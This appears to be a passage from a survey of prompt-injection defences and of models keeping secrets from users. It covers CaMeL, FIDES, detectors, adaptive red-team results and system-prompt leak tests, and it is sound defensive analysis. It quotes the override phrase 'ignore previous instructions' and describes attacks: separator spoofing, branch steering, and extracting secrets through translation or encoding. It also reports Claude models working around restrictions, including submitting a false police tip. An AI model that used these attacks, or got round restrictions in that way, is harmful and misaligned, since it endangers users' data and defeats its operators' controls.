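Anthropic reaches a similar rule by defining whom the model works for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, such as operators and users. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should consider, such as third parties in a conversation. The sender of an incoming email is normally a third party, so Claude should avoid harming the sender but has no duty to obey.

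Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they say that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. This is a good argument for a firm rule against obeying untrusted content, since an attacker can write whatever would make obedience seem sensible. The model still needs some judgement, because without it the model could not follow the steps in a setup file when the user wanted it to.

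### Marking the text and training the model

Stating the rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The easiest way to help is to change how the untrusted text looks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, describes several methods of this kind. Spotlighting transforms untrusted text so that it can't pass for an authoritative instruction. For example, software could put a special character between all the words of an email, so that the model can distinguish the email from other text at every point.

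A simpler method puts separators before and after the email. However, an attacker who guesses the closing separator can include it in the message, so that everything after it seems to come from outside the email. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling keeps changing the separators to prevent this. Other defences add a reminder not to follow instructions in the external text. A company can use any of these with a model it doesn't control, but they all depend on the model following the marks or reminders.

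Developers can make a model more likely to heed instructions from higher-ranking sources by training it to give them priority. This method is called Instruction Hierarchy.

StruQ gives instructions and data separate channels. A program in front of the model puts the trusted request in one channel and the untrusted text in the other, and developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions only from the first. This resembles how a database separates commands from data, except that the program can enforce only the separation of the channels. The model has to learn to ignore instructions in the data channel, so an unusual enough text might still get it to follow them. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) object in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* that StruQ needs a retrained model and a changed interface, which a company that rents access to a closed model may be unable to get.

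SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers. For the same context, answer a does the user's task and answer b obeys the planted instruction. A common form of preference optimisation minimises

L = −log σ(β[(log p(a) − log p₀(a)) − (log p(b) − log p₀(b))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes. The loss falls as a becomes more likely relative to b. Imitating good answers would only raise the probability of a, while this loss also penalises the model when b becomes more likely. However, p(b) never reaches zero, so SecAlign makes obedience less likely but doesn't rule it out.

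### Cleaning and screening what comes in

Developers can also add a program that removes or blocks injections before the main model reads them. Alam and colleagues built one that tracks where each part of a prompt came from. It scores user text and retrieved documents for suspicious phrases, then strips out fake role labels, such as a document line beginning "system:". It then blocks the request if lower-ranking text contains a forbidden phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".

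They tested the program on 150 requests they put together themselves. It stopped all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a typical delay of 0.04 milliseconds. The result is weaker than it looks because, even with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6 percent, the program would raise no false alarms on 50 harmless requests about one time in twenty. The comparison case, in which every attack gets through, may also overstate the program's benefit, because it counts every attack that reached the model, and a model might have ignored many of them.

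The attacks may also have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers' sample attack document contains one of the phrases on their list of patterns. Natanzi and Tang point out that filters based on particular words are fragile, because attackers can change a text's wording, script or language and keep its meaning. Alam and colleagues warn that intercepting every attack in this test doesn't guarantee robustness.

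DataFilter instead tries to remove the injected part and keep the rest. It reads the user's request along with the document to help decide what belongs. In a test by Copty and colleagues, it protected the agent 78 percent of the time. Their own version, which also considers the agent's purpose, reached 85 percent and left the agent about as useful on harmless tasks.

Some detectors look for signs that the text has changed what the model is doing. TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after the model reads a document, and uses linear probes to detect drift from the user's task. This requires access to the activations, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

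MELON detects hostile instructions using only the agent's behaviour. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool calls. If an agent asked to summarise a web page tries to send an email in both runs, the page probably prompted it. MELON could raise a false alarm when the user has told the agent to follow a page's instructions, because the page is then supposed to determine the calls.

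### Why text about injections sets off alarms

A security newsletter that explains prompt injection will quote some injections. A detector that has learned to associate certain words with attacks may block the newsletter, even though nothing in it is addressed to the agent. NotInject, a test set released with a detector called PIGuard, measures this error with harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. PIGuard's developers trained it specifically to make fewer such errors.

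The evidence that a phrase provides depends on who receives the text. Suppose that one email in 10,000 is an attack, and that 30 percent of attacks contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions". In an ordinary office, perhaps one harmless email in 100,000 contains it. The odds that an email with the phrase is an attack are then

(1 / 9,999) × (0.3 / 0.00001) ≈ 3

or three to one, a probability of about 75 percent. At a security company, 5 percent of harmless emails might contain the phrase. The second factor falls from 30,000 to 6, and the probability falls to about 0.06 percent. All these rates are invented, but they show how a detector that works well in one office can be nearly useless in another.

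In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt. Those prompts were about dangerous topics such as bombs, not about injections, so words typical of injections can't explain all of its false alarms.

Copty and colleagues argue that a detector should take the agent's job into account. Analysing an injection is normal work for a security agent, while a travel-planning agent has no reason to follow one. They extract an "intent profile" from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's settings. The profile lists the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must not do. They exclude the user's request because the user may be the attacker.

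The test used 887 examples for 35 agents. The detector sorted requests as harmless, outside the agent's job, abusive or malicious. With the profile, its average F1 score rose from 45 to 79 percent. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.) Half of that gain came from requests outside the agent's job, where F1 rose from 8 to 76 percent. Detecting these requests, such as asking a travel agent to write poetry, is useful, but it doesn't stop prompt injection.

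The second test is more relevant. It used over 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment that shows whether an attack actually changed anything. The detector judged each run after the agent had acted. It gave a run that had gone wrong a higher risk score than one that had not about 95 percent of the time with the profile, 90 percent with the agent's raw settings and 84 percent with no information about the agent. An existing detector, AlignmentCheck, did so 91 percent of the time. These figures measure how well the detectors rank runs; the false-alarm rate depends on the threshold an operator sets.

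### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees what failed and changes the attack. Many defences that looked strong in fixed tests proved weak in adaptive ones, and Anthropic warns in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

Its own results illustrate this. The fixed test comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in writing injections. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The adaptive test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves through search and reinforcement learning. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows results for models that reason before answering. The last column adds Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect tool results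 before the model acts on them.

| Model | Fixed test, 1 attempt | Fixed test, 15 attempts | Shade, share of attempts that succeed | Shade, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

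Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the fixed test, yet Shade broke it in more scenarios than it broke Opus 5. The non-coding tasks in the fixed test don't explain the difference, because the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 on the coding scenarios alone was only 0.3 percent after 15 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, resisted Shade better than any model in the table, with 7 scenarios broken, so general capability doesn't ensure resistance to injection.

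For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the number of successful attempts by 78 percent but the number of broken scenarios by only 42 percent. The second figure is more relevant when attempts take little effort or money, because an attacker who needs to succeed only once can fail many times first.

Shade has advantages over most real attackers because it trained on the same 40 scenarios, while they usually don't know how the target is set up and may be noticed after repeated attempts. But Shade was trained against earlier Claude models and ran unchanged against the new ones. An attacker that could also adapt to Fable 5.1 would probably do better.

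### Injection rates in late 2026

Most other developers' models did much worse than Claude on Gray Swan's fixed test. After 15 attempts, the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. The conditions differed, though. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general blocking filters, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services. Fable 5.1's filters also passed 23 percent of its runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This apparently didn't distort the result, because the attack success rates for the two models were nearly the same, with five successful attacks in their 7,124 combined runs.

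A model's score on a test can change when the test's owners add attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 percent for the same model on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks are probably the main reason for the increase, although Anthropic also changed which filters were running.

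The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. However, Anthropic says browser attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when those models run without the additional safeguards. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

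OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker, which OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced in July after the company found that its latest models had saturated the common tests. GPT-Red learns through self-play, by repeatedly attacking other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results from August. When GPT-Red played a user trying to override higher-ranking instructions, about 0.05 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions arrived through a tool, 3.77 percent succeeded, about 75 times the rate. The rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32 and 2.94 percent.

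Cross reports that in October GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent for robustness against direct attacks and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, 2.87 percent of indirect attacks succeeded, about a quarter fewer than against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so they may resist GPT-Red better than they would resist an unfamiliar attacker.

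OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are rates for single attempts, so they can't be compared with rates after 15 or 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported that 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the cumulative rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have passed 80 percent by the tenth. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and a single-attempt rate can't show which ones a particular user faces.

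A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If an attacker sent one to 100,000 agents and 0.1 percent obeyed, about 100 mailboxes would be exposed. The actual number would probably be much higher or much lower, because agents that run the same model tend to react to the same email in the same way. Even a low injection rate may therefore be too high for an agent that can send files or money, unless its developer also limits what it can do after reading.

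## What should an AI be allowed to do after reading untrusted text?

Suppose a user tells an assistant to summarise new emails and book any requested meetings. Alice, a colleague, has written to suggest Thursday at 3 pm. A stranger has written to tell the assistant to forward a signed contract from the user's mailbox to an outside address. Training makes a model less likely to obey the stranger, but a developer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey and limit the harm this can cause.

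### Old rules for secrecy and trust

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for computers that held military secrets. Every file and user has a level, such as "secret" or "public". Users may not read anything above their own level or write to anything below it. The ban on writing to lower levels prevents a program running for a user with access to secrets from copying a secret file into a public one.

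In 1977, Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity, which here means how far data can be trusted. A program may not read data less trusted than itself (no reading down) or change data more trusted than itself (no writing up). Applied strictly, these rules would stop the assistant from reading a stranger's email. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read untrusted data but its trust level then drops to that of the data.

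An email assistant needs both kinds of protection. Once it has read the contract and the stranger's email, it counts as both secret and untrusted. The table shows how the rules then treat two harmful actions.

| Action | Bell and LaPadula's rules | Biba's looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the contract to the outside address | Stopped, because a secret would go to a public place | Allowed, because the outside address is no more trusted than the stranger's email |
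| Add a false meeting to the user's private calendar | Allowed, because the calendar is as secret as the contract | Stopped, because an untrusted program would change trusted data |

Biba's version would also stop the assistant from booking Alice's real meeting, because the assistant dropped to "untrusted" when it read the stranger's email and stays at that level.

### One model to read and another to plan

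A developer can avoid this drop by using different models for reading and planning. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a two-model pattern that Willison first proposed in 2023. A privileged model has the tools and receives the user's request, but never sees the emails. A quarantined model reads the emails but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's results under names such as "$email-summary-1", and the privileged model can have a result displayed to the user without seeing its text.

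The stranger's instruction therefore reaches only a model that can't forward anything. But the pattern protects the choice of actions better than it protects the data those actions use. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then follow the planned steps but send the document to the attacker. In the inbox example, the stranger's email could get its sender added to the guest list for Alice's meeting.

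### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to protect the data as well. It handles the inbox request in four steps.

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program, written in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it in a fixed form, such as a date or an email address.
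3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags.
4. Before each tool call, a short policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. If it denies the call, the system can ask the user for approval.

For the inbox, the program might look like this:

```
emails = get_new_emails()
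summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", emails)
meeting = ask_quarantined("Find a meeting request", emails)
if meeting.found:
    create_event(meeting.time, meeting.guests)
show_user(summary)
```

No line of the program forwards a file, and the stranger can't add one, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the emails. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. The stranger could still change "meeting.guests", but that value is tagged as coming from incoming email. If the policy requires trusted guests, the interpreter stops the booking. It also stops the booking when the only guest is Alice, unless the user has already listed her as trusted or approves the call.

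CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software lists the paths the program could take and tests them against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and can try again. The number of times a loop will run isn't known in advance, so the software allows for any number and sometimes rejects a safe program.

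CaMeL's tracking also has a gap, described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program assigns it a value in a step that depends on a secret. If the secret makes the program skip that step, the variable keeps its public tag, but its unchanged value still reveals something about the secret. An attacker would need a program with this structure, and the planner never sees the attacker's text, so this is probably more a flaw in the guarantee than an easy attack. Garby and colleagues built an agent in a language whose tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. On simulated banking tasks, the agent resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs.

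### Tracing the labels through the inbox

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses flow labels. Each label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines data x with data y, the result is untrusted if either part is, and

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both parts may read the result. For the inbox, the labels could be as follows. An email's readers are its sender and recipients, and for the contract the example assumes one other reader, the company's lawyer.

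| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Everyone |
| Alice's email | No | User, Alice |
| Stranger's email | No | User, stranger |
| Contract | Yes | User, lawyer |
| Context after the planner reads both emails | No | User |

FIDES checks these labels against two policies. A trusted-action policy permits a consequential call, such as changing a calendar, only if the call is based on trusted data. A permitted-flow policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

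If the planner reads the emails itself, its context becomes untrusted. Forwarding the contract then violates both policies, because the context is untrusted and the outside address isn't one of the contract's permitted readers. Booking Alice's meeting also violates the trusted-action policy. Even a reply to Alice saying "Thursday is fine" violates both policies, because the planner wrote it after reading the stranger's email, which Alice isn't allowed to read. The assistant can still show the user a summary.

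FIDES can still make the booking by hiding the emails from the planner. It stores untrusted text in variables, much as the two-model pattern does, and the planner uses a quarantined model to check whether any email requests a meeting. The answer can only be yes or no, so it can't contain an instruction, and a developer may therefore choose a policy that lets the planner read it and still act. The quarantined model then puts the date, time and guests into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it.

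The stranger still has some influence under this policy. Each yes-or-no answer gives them at most one bit of influence, but ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations. A false meeting request could also lead to a false booking, because the policy allows the use of details from untrusted email.

A developer also has to decide whether sending data must satisfy both policies or only one. If it must satisfy both, the user can't deliberately send the contract to a new client. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies flow labels to the commands an agent runs on a computer, notes that requiring only one allows such exceptions safely. Data can then reach an unauthorised reader only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it.

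Costa and colleagues chose not to track everything an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent visits a supplier's website only when the contract is worth over a million dollars, the supplier can infer from a visit that the contract exceeds that amount. Preventing such leaks would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

### What the checks cost

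Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks, and the bottom row shows the number of successful injections in separate runs with attacks.

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
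| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Slack messages | 93 | 20 | 48 |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 of the 42 points lost. Its planner often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With the stronger model o1, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points, so part of the loss comes from the model's limited ability.

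The zeros in the bottom row depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues reviewed the successes AgentDojo had counted and excluded blocked calls, actions the policies allowed, and attacks that only altered text. These exclusions are reasonable for testing the policies, but a user might still care about altered text.

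Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite 67 percent on AgentDojo, and Debenedetti and colleagues later reported 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable". *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL that completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on the adapted version succeeded.

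The set-up may explain much of this difference. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify what the tools return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to get reasonable results, and noted that the original tests had also added them. The policies matter too, as Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks.

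Newer tests raise the question of whether the extra security justifies this drawback. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the selected older attacks without any defence, so the researchers generated harder ones. The table shows the results for the new cases.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not given |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
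| PromptArmor, which looks for injections and removes them | 7.5% | 90% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5 percent, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's advantage over PromptArmor may amount to two attacks. PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an assistant that handles nothing valuable. This fixed set of attacks is weak evidence for an assistant that can send contracts, because real attackers adapt.

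*INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that use a command shell and found no clear reduction in attacks, though a specially trained model did help. The researchers adapted the control themselves and warn that the result doesn't extend to every version of CaMeL. Still, the result suggests that developers can lose the protection when they move the design to a new kind of agent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual comparison, which counts only tasks that a protected agent finishes without help but lets the unprotected agent take any action. Real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions, so they counted how many approvals each agent would need. A basic system with flow labels needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. Their own agent, which uses the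 policies when planning its actions, needed up to 1.9 times fewer, and completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available.

Fewer approval requests should also make each approval more useful, since people who see too many tend to approve everything. But approving an outgoing message covers only that message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that approval doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

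### Simpler rules in products

CaMeL and FIDES need labels for data and policies for every tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a developer can apply without either. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

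The inbox assistant has all three. Meta suggests removing A by reading email only from trusted senders, removing B by keeping the agent away from real private data, or restricting C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Without B, the assistant couldn't summarise the user's inbox, and without A it would ignore most new contacts, so the practical choice is usually to restrict C. This stops the contract but also delays Alice's meeting until the user confirms it.

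An agent's properties may also change during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Communication is cut off first because the agent may still be following instructions from a web page when it opens the files.

Google's Chrome browser limits what its agent can do on each website. Google says Chrome keeps two lists of sites for each session. The agent can read sites on the read-only list, and it can also click and type on those on the read-writable list. A separate gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the model doesn't see content from any others, even when it appears in a frame on a permitted page. According to TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025), data from the permitted sites can go only to the writable ones.

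If the user reads email in the browser, these lists could stop the agent from pasting the contract into a form on the stranger's website. They wouldn't stop it from forwarding the contract by email, because the agent needs to write on the mail site to reply to Alice. Chrome therefore has another model check each proposed action against the user's goal. This model sees only a description of the action, not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. Google Cloud says CaMeL partly inspired this check.

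Several browser agents provided only weak separation between websites in early 2026. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents one site's code from reading another site's data. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests from January and February in which researchers stole data across sites through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They also found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, though it would require a successful injection. An agent that can read every open site can carry data between them, so the separation is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

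OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, limits how data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on February 13, 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI meant it for people and organisations at unusual risk, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks* reports that the company later extended it to personal accounts, including free ones.

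According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely and limits web browsing to cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. Browsing then sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, which prevents the leak in the tax-credit example, where a web request could have exposed the user's social security number. However, a cached page may be out of date, so the user may get yesterday's train times. OpenAI also warns that injections can still appear in cached pages and uploaded files and affect the accuracy of an answer.

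### When web access for reading also allows writing

A developer may give an agent a browser to look things up, but the same browser can usually fill in and submit forms. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

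In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

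The false tip also shows a limit of the Rule of Two. Submitting one requires no private data, so an agent with only properties A and C could do it and still satisfy the rule. In one of Meta's examples, a web research assistant may fill in forms on arbitrary sites as long as it has little access to private information. Meta does say the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes.

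A read-only list like Chrome's fits this problem better, because the agent could read the police page but not type in the form. A developer without such a list could block web requests that submit data and allow those that fetch pages. This would stop most form submissions, but some sites also act when a page is fetched, as when opening a link cancels a subscription.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But an agent that submits a form through a browser it is allowed to use might not trigger this classifier, so the browser needs its own limits.

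### Misleading content

Even if a stranger can't make the assistant forward the contract, they can still lie to it. They might send an email that contains no instructions but falsely claims that Alice's meeting has moved to Friday. The assistant could repeat that claim in its summary without breaking any policy on tool calls. The stranger could also use an email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require a tool's arguments to be trusted data, but a summary of incoming email has to use untrusted data.

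The summary can also carry an instruction to the user. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward a file to an outside address. If the assistant repeats the instruction, the user may mistake it for the assistant's own advice and forward the file. They suggest checking the agent's output for such instructions. A developer could also show the source of each statement in the summary, so the user can see that the instruction came from a stranger.

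False information can trigger an action that the plan already includes. Suppose the user says, "If anyone has cancelled a meeting, delete it from my calendar." The planner writes that branch before any model reads the emails, so a stranger can get a meeting deleted by sending a false cancellation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and found that it remained possible in a two-model design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker can choose among the plan's existing steps but can't add new ones, so a planner should avoid making irreversible actions depend on conditions that a stranger can satisfy.

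### When the plan depends on what the AI reads

Suppose Alice also writes in her email, "Before we meet, please update the budget and send it to Carol," and the user tells the assistant to do whatever Alice asks. A planner without access to the email can't determine that the task requires the budget file. CaMeL's program can contain branches, but the planner has to write them all in advance, and it can't cover every possible request.

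Costa and colleagues classified 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10 percent of its travel tasks, and over 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks as having a plan that depends on the data. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES can let the planner read the file, but this makes the context untrusted, so the policies block the payment.

In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because strangers could have written them. The planner judged a payment suspicious by its size alone and changed the password. It completed the task and broke no policy, but it never read the descriptions, which could have shown the payment to be harmless.

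The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because each click can change what they need to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that planning everything in advance preserved at most 57 percent of the performance of larger commercial models, even with five attempts at each task.

Kolluri and colleagues let the user vouch for a piece of text. If Alice's email contained ten requests, the user could endorse the email once and the assistant could carry out all ten with a trusted context, whereas without the endorsement the user might have to approve each action separately. But an endorsement covers the whole email, so if Alice had pasted in a paragraph from someone else, any instruction hidden there would become trusted too. Endorsement therefore works best for short texts that the user has read, and approving each action remains safer for anything that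 could send the contract.

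## Can an AI keep secret what it has been shown?

Flow labels can keep a contract away from outsiders, but an assistant must also hide some material from its own user. An operator may put business rules or a database password in the standing instructions. A support assistant looking up one customer's order may also retrieve another customer's record. The reading rule lets the model see this material, but the writing rule forbids it to tell the user.

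The simplest way to enforce the writing rule is to state it to the model. OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule called "Do not reveal privileged instructions", and operators can add similar orders. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well such orders work on 363 models from many companies. They put a meaningless 16-character code into each model's standing instructions and ordered the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code.

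The agent got an exact copy of the code from 296 of the models. Another 17 could not be tested, and 50 did not reveal the code, including the newest Claude and GPT-6 models. Most of the successful requests were ordinary editing tasks. For example, 116 models left the code in when the agent asked them to translate their instructions into French. A different request might still get the code from those 50 models. But some models might have been less likely to reveal the code if their instructions had called it a password.

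### Why checking the output works better

An instruction to keep something secret is only more text in the context, and the model has to weigh it against whatever the user writes. A separate program that searches each answer for the code will do so regardless of what the user writes. In the test by Serpa and colleagues, such a program would have caught all 296 leaks, because they counted only exact copies of the code as leaks.

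Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, instructions containing three secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. An attacking program sent ten messages per round, kept the five that had caused the largest leaks and rewrote them for the next round. Each secret in an answer added 0.3 to a leak score, the assistant's name added 0.1, and each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions added 0.05. The table shows when each of the nine set-ups reached a score of 0.9, the total for all three secrets.

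| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 or earlier |
| Input filter that looks for attacks | 39 |
| Orders never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| All of these defences together | Not in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | Not in 500 rounds |
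| All of these defences plus the output filter | Not in 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues report that the two set-ups with an output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. They ran each set-up three times, for 500 rounds each time. Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each set-up.

They attribute the result to the difference in size between the two tasks. An input filter has to recognise every way of asking for a secret, and the attacker can always invent another, whereas an output filter only has to compare the answer with a short, known list of secrets.

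### What the zero covers

The output filter and the leak score both searched for exact text. If the model had encoded the login token, spelled it out one character at a time, or reworded the instructions, the filter would have let the answer through and the score would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It makes the score of zero leaks much less impressive, because the filter removed almost exactly what the score counted. The attacking program also used the score to choose which messages to develop, so little steered it toward messages that would draw out disguised secrets.

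The result of zero therefore shows that a text search reliably finds exact copies. The researchers tested only single messages, so the result doesn't cover a secret split across several answers. They also report no tests with harmless requests, so it is unknown how often these would be wrongly refused. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

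The set-up with every defence except the output filter did better than the paper's main conclusion suggests. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score for any leak was 0.1. Revealing any one of the three secrets exactly would have scored 0.3, so none of them leaked in exact form. In that run, the output filter could have stopped only leaks of the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions.

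Exact-match filters do worse in tests that count disguised copies. *PSM* (2025) includes a filter that blocks any five consecutive words from the standing instructions. When attackers asked for the answer in another language, they still succeeded in 11 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found a similar gap in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an option to block code that matches public code. Copilot withheld a famous function from a video game, but produced it with French variable names when the prompt used French names. In their own tests, models blocked from copying a text sometimes produced a near-copy without being prompted to, such as by writing "&" for "and".

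A developer can extend an exact-match filter to undo common encodings and ignore spaces, but can't list every way to disguise the text. Another model could look for paraphrases, but this would give up the certainty that made the simple filter attractive.

### Secrets that are meanings

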